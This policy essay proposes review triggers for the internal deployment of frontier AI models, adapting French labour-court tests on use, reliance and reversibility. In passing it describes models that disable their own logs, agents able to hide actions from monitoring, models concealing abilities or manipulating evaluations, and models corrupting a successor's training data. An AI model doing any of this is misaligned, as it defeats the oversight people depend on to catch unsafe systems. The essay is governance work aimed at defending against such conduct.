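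| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | "Placing on the market" | Yes, but its application to internal use is disputed | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, for models that have them |
| EU Code of Practice | "Use" of a model | Yes: includes the signatory's own use | Signatory must first find the systemic risks acceptable by its own criteria |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | "Deploy" | Yes: outside the developer's custody | Compliance with the evaluation programme beforehand |
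| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release | Hashim and colleagues give no definition | Approval beforehand |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | "Internal or external deployment" | Hashim and colleagues give no definition | Testing by government evaluators beforehand |

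## A review trigger built from the labour tests

Several of these laws leave open how much use turns a trial into an introduction, the question MetLife and its works council argued about. The courts answered it by looking at who used a tool, what happened to its output and whether the employer had already committed itself. A lab already records many of these facts, or easily could, so it could write a rule that uses them to set the deadline for finishing a safety review.

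Nobody seems to have proposed borrowing these tests from labour law, although an article in a specialist journal would be easy to miss. Writers on internal deployment have borrowed from other fields. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for biological agents, new chemicals, pesticides, nuclear reactor research, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points to the inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants and to drug trials, for which companies must submit protocols before starting. The rule that follows is therefore new. It is based on the cases, but no court, regulator or lab has endorsed it. Its numbers have even less authority, because none of the judges set a numerical threshold.

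In the closest existing proposal, Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could begin when a system does "consequential work the organization relies on", reaches sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. They warn that such criteria depend on companies' own reports. A mechanical threshold, such as the total computing power a model has used to answer requests, is easier to verify but may not correspond closely to the danger. The labour tests can combine some advantages of both approaches, provided each test relies on a record that someone outside the team can check.

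### Questions, records and thresholds

Under the rule, a lab must finish a safety review before any step that would meet one of the tests below. Reversibility has two rows because a lab may be able to withdraw a model but not undo what the model has done.

| Test | Question | Record | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Do staff do their ordinary work with the model? | Access list with dates; sample of sessions; default settings of internal tools | 50 people (or a tenth of the staff concerned, if fewer) have had access and keep the result in at least a fifth of sessions; or the model becomes any team's default |
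| Reliance | Do code, research choices or security decisions go ahead on the model's output without full human checking? | Approval logs for code; records of who designed each experiment; logs of who closed each security alert | One unchecked security decision or change to training or safeguard code; otherwise 5% of the model's code changes, or of the computing power for experiments |
| Reversibility of access | Could the lab withdraw the model and carry on working? | Dated trial of switching back; status of the previous model | The lab cannot return every team to the previous model within one working day |
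| Reversibility of effects | Could the lab find and undo what the model has done? | Labels on code the model wrote; list of datasets and training runs that contain its output | The lab merges unlabelled code, or starts training another model on the output |

The test of use counts everyone who has had access since the first day. If it counted only current users, a lab could avoid review by rotating access among groups of 49. The figure of 50 is a judgement about how many users an evaluation team can supervise. The team can still talk to a few dozen users and look at what they did, but it cannot do this with several hundred.

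A session counts as a real task if the user keeps the result, for example by adding the code to the company's software. This follows the distinction between ordinary work and prepared problems whose answers the evaluators throw away. The threshold is a fifth rather than zero because evaluators occasionally keep a useful answer. The lab should exclude automated test runs, since a few thousand of them overnight could push the share of real tasks below the threshold.

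A default setting matters because people have to do something to avoid it. It also has an exact date, which makes it the easiest of these facts to prove.

The table omits duration because the French cases gave no clear number of months to copy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, considered asking labs how long each internal deployment had run but prioritized other questions. Time can still be useful if a lab must give every trial an end date, because the lab can then treat a trial that runs past that date as ordinary use.

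Counting people works badly when a model does most of its work as an autonomous agent, because one engineer may start hundreds of agents. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs disclose the share of their computing power for running models that is used by internally deployed models, averaged over a month. A lab could calculate the same share for a single model and treat, say, 5% as equivalent to 50 users.

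For reliance, an engineer's check of a change counts as "full" if they understand that part of the software, read the whole change and are free to reject it. Approving 400 lines in ten seconds does not count, and neither does reading only the passages that another AI model has flagged. The log will usually record approval times. Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose what share of the changes to their training pipelines a human expert reviews, and by what method. They put this among their four most important disclosures, but accept that the figures may have to stay private because they could reveal gaps in oversight.

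A percentage threshold is too lenient for the most sensitive code, because a lab that checks 99% of the changes to its safeguards has still let a model alter those safeguards unsupervised. For routine code, engineers would soon stop respecting a rule that required a review after a single unread change.

Research choices are harder to measure, because a researcher who follows a model's suggestion may have thought it through or simply agreed. Delaney and colleagues propose comparing the computing power used for experiments that humans designed and coded with the power used for experiments that AI models designed and coded. A lab could calculate this from records of who set up each run, though the figure doesn't show how carefully anyone thought.

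CS Group had to consult its works council before anyone relied on its new software, because management had already said what it would use the data for. The review trigger should likewise apply to plans. Once a lab issues an instruction that lets the model's code merge after automated tests alone, it has decided to rely on the model, and it should finish the review before the instruction takes effect. If the lab waited until 5% of the changes had merged unread, the review would come too late to serve its purpose.

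A lab that says it can withdraw a model should already have tried doing so. A dated trial in which every team goes back to the previous model for a day is much better evidence than an assurance that switching back would be simple. It would also show whether any project depends on the new model.

The effects of merged code gradually become harder to undo. The lab can easily remove a faulty change on the first day, but three months later, other engineers may have built on it, and removing it could break their work. No particular day marks when a change can no longer be undone, so the threshold uses labels instead of a date. Without the labels, the lab would not know where to start looking.

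Training a successor is a clearer break. A lab cannot simply delete a document from a trained model. The dependable remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the data went in and train again, and the longer training has run, the more of it the lab has to repeat. Delaney and colleagues list several ways a misbehaving model could corrupt its successor, including through synthetic training data, reinforcement learning environments and the evaluations themselves, and warn that the effects could compound over time and be hard to detect. That is a good reason to make the start of training a threshold by itself, even if only two people are using the older model.

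### Who checks the records

The team that wants to use a model should not decide alone whether it has met a test. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a department that reports directly to the board and can examine logs, monitoring systems and code. They note that audits of a model's dangerous capabilities need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly. Auditors of access controls and logging can rely more on ordinary IT skills, and those controls change more slowly. An auditor checking the trigger would mostly look at access lists, approval logs and default settings, so the check should cost much less than the safety review itself. However, judging whether staff really read what they approved needs somebody who understands the code.

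The auditor must be able to see these records from the first day. In the France Télévisions case, the works council asked for a long list of documents about the two AI tools, including studies of their effects on jobs. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris refused the request because the consultation had not yet begun. Kwon and Casper describe the same circular problem in AI regulation, where a regulator needs information to show that a system falls within its powers but cannot demand that information until it has shown this. A trigger would have the same flaw if the auditor could open the access list only after the lab had admitted meeting the threshold.

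### An invented example

The lab, dates and figures in this example are invented. The lab has 1,500 researchers and engineers, all of whom will eventually use its new model.

On 1 June, 12 evaluators start giving the model prepared problems in a sandbox and discard its answers. On 10 June, 60 volunteers begin using it for their own work and keep the result in 45% of their sessions. An engineer reads every change before it enters the company's code. On 25 June, the model becomes the default for all 1,500 people. From then on, routine code can merge after automated tests, and 10% of the model's changes merge without anyone reading them. The lab labels everything the model writes and keeps the previous model ready, and has tested that every team can switch back to it within a day. On 30 June, it starts training its next model partly on this model's output.

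| Day | Step | Use | Reliance | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1 June) | 12 evaluators, prepared problems | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| 10 (10 June) | 60 volunteers, own work | Met | Not met | Not met |
| 25 (25 June) | Default for 1,500 staff, some code unread | Met | Met | Not met |
| 30 (30 June) | Output trains the next model | Met | Met | Met: effects |

If any one test is enough, the lab must finish its first review before 10 June. If the rule requires two, the deadline is 25 June, when 60 people have had the model for 15 days, or 900 person-days. If it requires all three, the deadline is 30 June. By then, 1,500 people have also had the model for five days, which brings the total to 8,400 person-days of access for ordinary work before any compulsory review.

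Under the stricter rule, the evaluators' nine days supply the evidence for the review. A boundary based on availability alone, as in the definition that Stix and colleagues use, would arguably already count those 12 people's access as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues want labs to test for scheming before internal use, but somebody needs access to the model to run the tests. Leaving a small, isolated evaluation stage below the threshold avoids this difficulty.

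### Any one test or all three

The argument for requiring all three tests is that most harmless trials would not trigger a review. A trial in which sixty volunteers use a slightly better coding assistant may not warrant a formal review, and the Paris judge in the Copilot case would probably have agreed. French judges also tend to weigh several facts together, as in the MetLife case, where the number of users and the length of the pilot both counted.

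But a rule that requires all three conditions would miss some of the most worrying uses. Suppose five researchers let a model rewrite the lab's training code around the clock and read only a sample of the changes. This would meet the reliance test on the first day and perhaps the reversibility test a week later, but it would never meet the use test, because only five people are involved and the model isn't their team's default. Similarly, if the invented lab decided not to train a successor on the output and kept labelling its code, 1,500 people could use the model for a year without a review.

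None of the courts required all three tests to be met. MetLife lost although it could switch its tools off. CS Group lost although its staff had not yet started using the new software and it could still have cancelled the project. The cases suggest that one strong factor can be enough, so the trigger should apply when a lab meets any one test.

This makes the rule stricter than French law in one respect, because the volunteers in the Copilot case were probably doing real work too. The added strictness is justified because a model with access to a lab's systems can harm people who never agreed to the trial.

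The choice of thresholds can matter almost as much as the choice between requiring one test and requiring all three. If the threshold for use were a tenth of the staff concerned, without the alternative of 50 people, the invented lab could give the model to 149 people without reaching the threshold. The 60 volunteers would then not trigger a review, and the first review would be due on 25 June instead of 10 June. This 15-day delay is three quarters of the gap between the strictest and most lenient versions of the rule. A lab could therefore adopt the any-one rule in public and quietly weaken it by setting high thresholds.

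The main drawback of the any-one rule is that it requires more reviews. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own proposal for reports after every significant change, since companies could rush frequent reports. Varying the depth of the reviews would help. Delaney and colleagues would make a report as thorough as the increase in risk requires and let a lab reuse recent evaluations that are still valid. The review before 10 June could then be fairly short, if the volunteers' version of the model has few permissions. The one before 25 June should be longer, because it covers 25 times as many people and code that nobody reads.

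### A separate review for each stage

Passing the first review should not entitle the lab to take the later steps. Under a rule like the French one on staged decisions, the invented lab needs separate reviews before 10 June, 25 June and 30 June. The first review covers volunteers whose code an engineer always reads, so it provides little evidence about what happens when nobody reads the code.

Stages also have a practical advantage, because by 25 June the lab can draw on fifteen days of the volunteers' experience, including faults that the prepared problems did not reveal. The last review can concentrate on the model's output as training data, for example by checking whether the model has slipped insecure code or false results into its successor's dataset.

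A lab could make these later reviews a formality by deciding everything at the start. Suppose the minutes of a 28 May meeting show that management has already approved the rollout to all 1,500 people. In the Paris order of January 2024, the company lost because its trial carried out a decision it had already made. By that reasoning, the hypothetical lab's volunteer trial is the start of the rollout, and would be even with only 20 volunteers.

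In its later order on France Télévisions, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris asked whether discussing the details afterwards could still call the decision itself into question. The lab can apply the same test by asking whether the review before 25 June could still stop the rollout. If the reviewers can only adjust the permissions and the timetable, the lab should review the whole rollout before the volunteers start.

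### What may continue during a suspension

If the lab does not finish a review in time, or finds a serious fault, it need not stop everything. The Créteil judge suspended a publisher's AI tools but let its working groups on AI continue. In the example, a failed review on 24 June would keep the model from the 1,500 staff, but the 12 evaluators would continue working in their sandbox because someone must find out what went wrong.

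This goes a little further than the Créteil order. The publisher's working groups could plan for AI, but the order did not state that they could keep using the suspended tools. Ollivier's view in Semaine sociale Lamy (2025) is that an employer may compare AI systems without consultation. That gives the extension some support, but no court has applied this view to a tool already suspended.

The 60 volunteers started after a review of their own, so an unfinished review of the next stage is no reason to stop them. But if the reviewers discover that the model has been disabling its own logs, that finding also undermines the earlier review, and the volunteers should lose access the same day. The rule should include this explicitly, because the Mediagen order left it unclear whether existing users could continue, and a lab in a hurry would choose the reading that lets them.

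The exemption is safe only if exploratory work has limits that an auditor can verify: named people, a sandbox, an end date and a ban on using the results outside the evaluation. A lab could send these details to its auditor or regulator in a one-page notice on day 1. As CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* notes, some recent collective agreements in France provide for informing the CSE before a test phase, and a CSE that knows about a test is less likely to demand a consultation while it lasts. A regulator might likewise be more patient with a lab that had told it about a trial in advance.

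### When a new checkpoint needs a fresh review

During these weeks, the lab may replace the model with a later checkpoint several times. A full review of each checkpoint would be impossible, and a single review would soon be out of date. The French cases on upgrades support a fresh review when staff use a checkpoint for new purposes. A safety rule should also require one after a large gain in ability.

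Delaney and colleagues have a list that suits this purpose. Their reporting duty applies to an internal system that poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, for one of three reasons: it is more capable, it has fewer safety features, or its training makes misalignment harder to rule out. A model that reasons in strings of numbers people cannot read is an example of the third. Adding one tool, fixing a bug or rewriting the model's standing instructions does not by itself trigger the duty. For a system the duty covers, the developer must update the safety case whenever the model's abilities, inclination to cause harm or opportunities to do so have become riskier since the last report.

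To decide whether a new checkpoint needs review, the lab should compare it with the last checkpoint it reviewed for the same use. A released model is a less reliable comparison because customers cannot give it access to the lab's training code. A checkpoint no more capable than the public product could still be dangerous if the lab last reviewed a much weaker version for that use.

The lab should also compare each checkpoint with the last version it reviewed, not only with the checkpoint before it. Suppose the version reviewed before 10 June scored 40 points on a test of hacking ability, and the lab has promised a fresh review after a gain of five points. New checkpoints on 14, 18 and 22 June score 42, 44 and 46. Each gains only two points, so comparing consecutive checkpoints would not trigger a review. But the last checkpoint is six points above the reviewed version, so the lab must finish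 a new review before staff get it on 22 June.

A reviewed model can also split into variants for different purposes, each of which then develops separately, as Kwon and Casper describe. Further training on the company's own code could make a variant much better at navigating internal systems. The lab should compare every variant with the reviewed model. To save effort, it could review only the riskiest of several similar variants and explain why the result covers the others, as Delaney and colleagues allow for their reports. A "helpful-only" variant would always need its own review because it lacks safeguards that the reviewed model had.

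A review trigger needs a stricter deadline than existing proposals set for reports. Delaney and colleagues give the developer 14 days to send an update when a change seriously undermines an earlier safety case. That is reasonable for informing a regulator, but staff may be using the new checkpoint during those 14 days. The lab therefore has to finish the comparison before it switches them over. This may take only hours if the lab runs the same automated tests on every checkpoint.

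Someone must also settle disputes about whether a change is large enough to trigger a review. At CS Group, the works council asked, as a last resort, for a court-appointed expert to examine the algorithms and report within two months. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre did not need to rule on the request because the council had won on its main claim. Two months would be too long for a checkpoint that the lab may replace next week. It would be more practical for the auditor to decide within a day or two, while the lab keeps using the reviewed version.

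A calendar limit is still useful for changes that no test picks up. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if there is a significant change in how a developer uses its internal models, but they leave the definition of a significant change to future work. The checkpoint rule is one possible definition. Large developers could also use it under California's SB 53, which, according to Kwon and Casper, requires them to explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

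### Giving content to "extensively"

The same framework could define "extensively", which SB 53 leaves undefined. A lab might write that it uses a model extensively once 50 people have had access and use it for real work, once it is any team's default, once security decisions or changes to training code go ahead without a full human check, or once another model starts training on its output. An investigator could check each condition against a dated record.

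Of the possible meanings that Kwon and Casper list, the definition directly covers volume of use and reliance. It covers integration only in part, through default settings and training runs, and uses duration only to catch trials that continue past their end date.

The definition fits the statute's wording better in some cases than in others. Most people would call it extensive use if 1,500 employees had a model as their default, but they might not say the same of five researchers who let it change the training code, however serious the consequences. A lab is free to adopt the broader meaning in its own framework, and SB 53 would then require the lab to follow it. A regulator that imposed the same meaning on an unwilling lab would have a weaker legal case, at least for the parts that don't depend on the amount of use. New York's new office could try to resolve this by adopting rules, but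 a lab could still argue in court that the office had interpreted "extensive" too broadly.

The definition also helps meet the requirement that the review be "part of the decision" to use a model extensively, even if access grows gradually. Somebody still has to create the fiftieth account, change the default, edit the rule for merging code and start the training run. If the lab's systems block those four actions until the reviewer has signed off, the lab no longer has to notice that a trial has become extensive use.

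## What such a trigger would miss, and the alternatives

A lab that blocks those four actions until a reviewer signs off would be applying tests that courts developed for a different problem. French judges suspended AI tools so that employees' representatives could comment on changes to the employees' work. A safety review, however, mostly protects people outside the company, who cannot see the lab's access list and may not know that the model exists.

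### Protecting staff and protecting outsiders

In French law, consulting the works council (CSE) has value even if the tool turns out to be harmless. An employer that skips a compulsory consultation has broken the law, and the CSE need not show that anyone was harmed. Judges can therefore treat a video tool and a chatbot much alike. A safety review, by contrast, is worth having only because some models are dangerous. Outsiders are no worse off if a lab skips the review of a harmless model, but skipping the review of a dangerous one may cause them harm that no court can repair. Under a safety rule that treats all models alike, labs will waste time reviewing weak models and may review strong ones too late.

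Someone who defends applying the labour tests to AI labs could reply that the tests mainly determine when an examination should happen. They identify the point at which an organisation starts to depend on a tool that nobody outside management has examined. After that point, an examination is harder to carry out, no matter whom it is meant to protect. This argument holds for only some of the tests.

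The reliance test works best when the purpose changes from protecting employees to protecting outsiders. An engineer who reads every line a model writes can catch a dangerous mistake before it reaches a customer. That protection is lost once nobody reads the code, and outsiders have as much reason to care about this as employees do.

Whether the lab can undo the model's effects matters even more for safety than in labour law. Loiseau, writing for CMS, says that consulting a works council on a project the employer has already completed is in principle pointless, because the council's opinion can no longer have any effect. Loiseau gives moving a company to new premises as an example of a step that is hard to reverse. A safety review, however, can still be useful after an irreversible step. If a lab has already trained a successor on a faulty model's output, a late review cannot undo the training,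 but the lab can still learn from it not to trust the successor.

Of the works council tests, the number of users transfers worst to AI labs. A CSE counts employees because each one's job may change. For people outside the lab, one engineer whose model can reach production servers may matter more than 500 colleagues who use it to summarise documents. The trigger still includes headcount because it is a rough sign that the evaluators can no longer watch everyone, but a lab with a better measure of the model's access could reasonably drop it.

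### Harm before staff use

Gomez and colleagues list several ways a model can do harm before release, including misuse inside the company, theft and harmful actions by the system itself. Theft shows the trigger's limits most clearly. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, exist from the first checkpoint onwards, so a thief can copy them before any engineer has used the model for ordinary work. Testing the model's behaviour would not help much either, because a model that refuses every dangerous request is just as easy to steal.

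Training and evaluation carry risks of their own. OpenAI paused both for its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026. It resumed training, and internal use of its most advanced models, on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

A lab needs a separate rule for training, even if the trigger was never meant to cover that stage. A works council has no say when an outside firm writes software that the employer later buys, and this is not generally seen as a defect in labour law. But a lab both writes the software and uses it as an employer, so it cannot leave the earlier risks to somebody else. One candidate for the rule is OpenAI's early guidelines for safety documentation during training, which cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of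 incidents in which a model misbehaves.

Regular inspections would guard against theft and escape better than any trigger, because both depend largely on the lab's access controls and network security. Gomez and colleagues discuss yearly, half-yearly, quarterly and continuous audits. A lab could have its containment inspected every quarter, whatever model it was training.

Even a good inspection may find that the records are unreliable. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had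 not verified the fixes.

That finding is a problem for a trigger built on logs, because if agents can act without leaving a record, a lab may pass the threshold for reliance without knowing it. Access lists and default settings are safer evidence, because administrators create them and other staff can see whether they are accurate. An auditor should determine the date from those records where possible and treat activity logs as supporting evidence.

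### Small teams and AI users

A handful of people can do the most dangerous work in a lab. The trigger partly covers this, because a single unchecked change to training code requires a review, however few people are involved. It is harder to apply when the users are AI systems, which Stix and colleagues point out can have privileged access to an in-house model, just as employees can.

Suppose a lab uses a small model to monitor its other agents and flag suspicious actions. The access list may include only two administrators, yet the safety of everything else depends on that model. Stix and colleagues think small, specialised systems are generally unlikely to pose severe risks, but they mention such monitors as an exception. The reliance test applies as soon as the monitor closes an alert without a human check. But a bad monitor is more likely to fail by raising no alert, which leaves no decision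 in the log to count. The lab should therefore treat using a model as a monitor as a change to its safeguards, and finish the review before the monitor is switched on.

The trigger would also miss misuse by an insider. One researcher could ask a "helpful-only" model for help with a cyberattack without merging any code or training another model. The lab would have reviewed that variant separately, but passing the review does not determine who may use it afterwards. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access, based on what each person needs and possibly on security clearance. Tiered access addresses this risk better than lowering the headcount threshold, because any threshold above one user would miss a lone employee.

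The headcount could also weight users by their permissions, so that one engineer who can change production systems counts as ten ordinary users. But the figure of ten would be a guess, and a lab would soon be arguing with its auditor about the weighting instead of the risk.

### Renewed pilots

A lab could try to avoid reviews by running one short trial after another, and French law only partly addresses this. CMS reads the MetLife order to mean that a CSE could demand a consultation once an experiment had gone on too long, but the Paris judge in the Copilot case did not have to decide what would happen if the employer extended its trial. A CSE could also argue that each renewal is a new decision under the rule on staged decisions, but none of the French orders on AI involved a chain of short trials.

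The France Télévisions case shows how long an employer can go unchallenged. Staff had been using Mediagen for months, but the CSE demanded a consultation only after learning in February 2025 that the company would offer the platform to everyone. The judge still ordered the consultation, partly because the CSE's opinion could improve the final decision.

Loiseau's comments on that order suggest a problem with waiting so long. Loiseau argues that a judge should suspend a tool only if the company can still take the council's opinion into account, and should weigh the opinion's usefulness against the harm of stopping. That is sensible in a single case, but it favours an employer that keeps renewing its pilot, because as staff depend more on the tool, a suspension does more harm and an opinion is likely to change less.

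The review trigger has a similar weakness. Suppose a lab gives 40 engineers a new model for three weeks and renews the trial three times with the same people. After twelve weeks, the model still has fewer than 50 users and no trial has run past its end date, but the engineers have had 3,360 person-days of access. That is almost four times as much as the volunteers in the invented example had before the rollout.

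A limit on total access would close this gap. If 1,000 person-days of ordinary work required a review, the 40 engineers would reach the limit on day 25, early in their second trial. The count would have to carry over when the lab replaced the checkpoint or renamed the project. Evaluators' time in a sandbox should not count, because the lab may need months of it to find out whether the model is safe.

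### Who could enforce a review

The CSE at France Télévisions heard about the rollout at a meeting, had a right to be consulted and could ask a judge to stop it. The people a frontier model might harm usually have no such information and no comparable right.

Even with these advantages, the CSE waited almost five months for a ruling, a long time for an interim procedure. According to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé* (2025), the CSE voted to sue on 7 April 2025, the hearing took place on 1 July and the judge ruled on 2 September. A lab might have replaced the disputed model by then, so a safety rule would need someone who could act within days.

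Even a regulator with the necessary powers could act only after learning that the lab had missed a deadline. New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework, but a fine comes after the breach and does not withdraw the model. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration's AI task force has told labs to report incidents. These reports also come after the fact, since a lab that starts using a model without a review may have nothing to report until something goes wrong.

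Employees would often be the first to know of a violation. A trigger based on dated facts would make whistleblowers easier to believe, because they would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, only report that it became the default on 25 June and that the reviewer had not signed off. A regulator could check both facts in an afternoon. But the employee would still risk their career by reporting, and on a project with five researchers, management could easily guess who did it.

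A works council could occasionally help directly. A frontier lab with at least 50 employees in France must consult its works council (the CSE) on new technology likely to affect their work, which could include an unreleased model. The CSE would be defending employees' working conditions, and a suspension would probably apply only in France. Still, a judge could intervene before the lab's French engineers got the model, and most outsiders have little hope of achieving that.

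The outside auditors that six companies have agreed to hire look more promising. The companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with their accord with the administration. They have committed to minimum standards for internal controls by the same date. These controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is as important during internal use as after release.

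However, Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. An auditor who finds that a lab has skipped a review can tell the board, but the published commitments do not mention any power to stop the model or go to court. The auditor is like the expert a CSE appoints, who writes the report but leaves it to the council to sue, except that here there is no council that could sue.

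A contract could supply part of what is missing by authorising the lab's auditor to notify a named regulator within one working day if staff passed a threshold before the review was complete. The lab might accept this more readily than a right to suspend the model, because the auditor would report only a date and not confidential test results. Independence would remain a problem, because a lab that pays its auditor can choose a more accommodating one next year. Gomez and colleagues consider fully outsourced audits less open to doubts about independence than in-house ones, but more of a security risk.

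### Rival triggers

The simplest alternative is to require a review before any internal use. Stix and colleagues propose something close to this. Besides tests for scheming, they want labs to prepare a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. This would cover the five researchers and the endlessly renewed pilot without anyone having to count users.

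But a ban on all unreviewed use would have to exempt evaluation, and a lab would then be inclined to call its first pilot an evaluation. Regulators would still have to tell the two apart, which was the problem in the works council cases. The ban would also delay every model, including one that is no better than its predecessor. Stix and colleagues limit their proposals to highly advanced systems, which avoids much of this delay but requires someone to decide which systems are advanced enough.

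A capability threshold answers that question directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses one, and at the Critical level it requires safeguards "irrespective of deployment plans". The German consent rule similarly depends on what software can record. Under a capability threshold, weak models are not delayed, but a strong one may have to wait until its safeguards are ready, however long that takes.

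The threshold's two main weaknesses are that a lab can start to trust an unchanged model with more important work without crossing it, and that the lab usually designs the tests, sets the passing score and interprets the result. METR and Anthropic could still disagree, months later, about whether models already in use had crossed a warning threshold. Tests can also underestimate a model, either because the evaluators failed to draw out an ability or because the model concealed it.

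Lawmakers in California and New York chose training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to decide which models their laws cover. A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, so it could schedule a review in advance and lose little time. The figure is also hard to dispute. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute, and a little further training can add a dangerous skill.

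A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has been growing four to five times a year. If that continued, the largest model in two years would use 16 to 25 times as much compute as today's largest, and many fairly ordinary models would exceed a threshold that only the largest model reaches today. OpenAI uses legal compute thresholds in its Frontier Governance Framework but not in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its own approach to the most serious risks. This suggests that OpenAI uses compute to determine its legal duties but doesn't consider it a good measure of danger.

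Fixed waiting periods are the most predictable option. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a federal scheme under which labs can give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, though the agencies cannot approve or block a launch. Amodei's proposed wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days is longer than that 30-day window but, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, would apply only to work on more capable models.

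Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. A 30-day wait takes up a little over a quarter of that interval. A 90-day wait takes up more than four fifths, so a competitor that did not wait could gain almost a full generation. Whether the delay improves safety depends on what happens during it. An evaluation team can use 30 days well, but if nobody examines the model, the lab starts using the same model a month later.

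| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Delay | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any internal use | Small teams and short pilots | Harm during training and testing; heavier reliance later | Some for every model it covers | Stix and colleagues, for highly advanced systems |
| Capability threshold | Dangerous models, even before staff use | Hidden abilities; heavier reliance on an unchanged model | None below the threshold; possibly long above it | OpenAI, in its Preparedness Framework |
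| Training compute | Large models, before training starts | Efficient smaller models; changes in use | Little, if the lab plans ahead | California and New York, to define which models they cover |
| Fixed wait | Problems that take time to find, if someone is looking | Use of earlier checkpoints; changes after the wait | The full period, whatever the tests show | Amodei, for work on stronger models |
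| Labour tests | Growing use, unchecked work and effects that are hard to undo | Training, theft and lone misuse | Little for small trials; more at each expansion | No lab or regulator so far |

### A capability threshold first, the labour tests afterwards

A capability threshold can apply before anyone uses a model, but it ignores later changes in how the model is used. The labour tests track use closely but may start too late for a very capable model. A lab could therefore use the threshold to decide whether it must finish a review before the first trial, and the labour tests to decide when later reviews are due.

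The evaluators would run the same tests on every new model in a sandbox and compare the results with those of the last model the lab had reviewed for the same work. If the new model did much better, the lab would finish a full review before any volunteer started. Otherwise, the volunteers could start, and the lab would need a review only when one of the labour tests was met.

If the invented lab had planned a trial with 20 volunteers instead of 60, the trial would not have met the test of use, and a much more capable model could have started ordinary work without a review. The capability threshold would have required the lab to review the model first. The labour tests would still be needed for a model that showed no gain in capability but began to approve its own changes to the safeguards.

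The labour tests should apply whether or not a model has reached the capability threshold. If they applied only after the threshold had triggered a first review, a model just below it could spread through the whole company without ever being reviewed. The lab should have to finish the first review before 50 people use the model for real work or before it meets any of the other labour tests, and reaching the capability threshold should only make that review happen earlier.

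The lab would also have an interest in a low score, so unfinished tests should count as a large gain, as should results that the evaluators think the model may have manipulated. The lab would then have to show that a model's first review can wait, and an auditor could check whether the tests were complete without repeating them.

For most small updates, the trigger would add almost no delay, because the lab would run these tests anyway. A large gain in capability would mean a longer delay. If a full review took two weeks after the evaluators finished, the volunteers in the example would start on 24 June instead of 10 June, and the reviewers would have no evidence from real work. That is a loss, but when a model has just become much better at breaking into computer systems, using its first weeks on the company network to look for faults is risky.

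The lab would also need a separate threshold for each dangerous ability. A new checkpoint might gain 12 points on a hacking test and none on eleven other tests. Its average would rise by one point, so a rule based on the average would let the volunteers start the same day.
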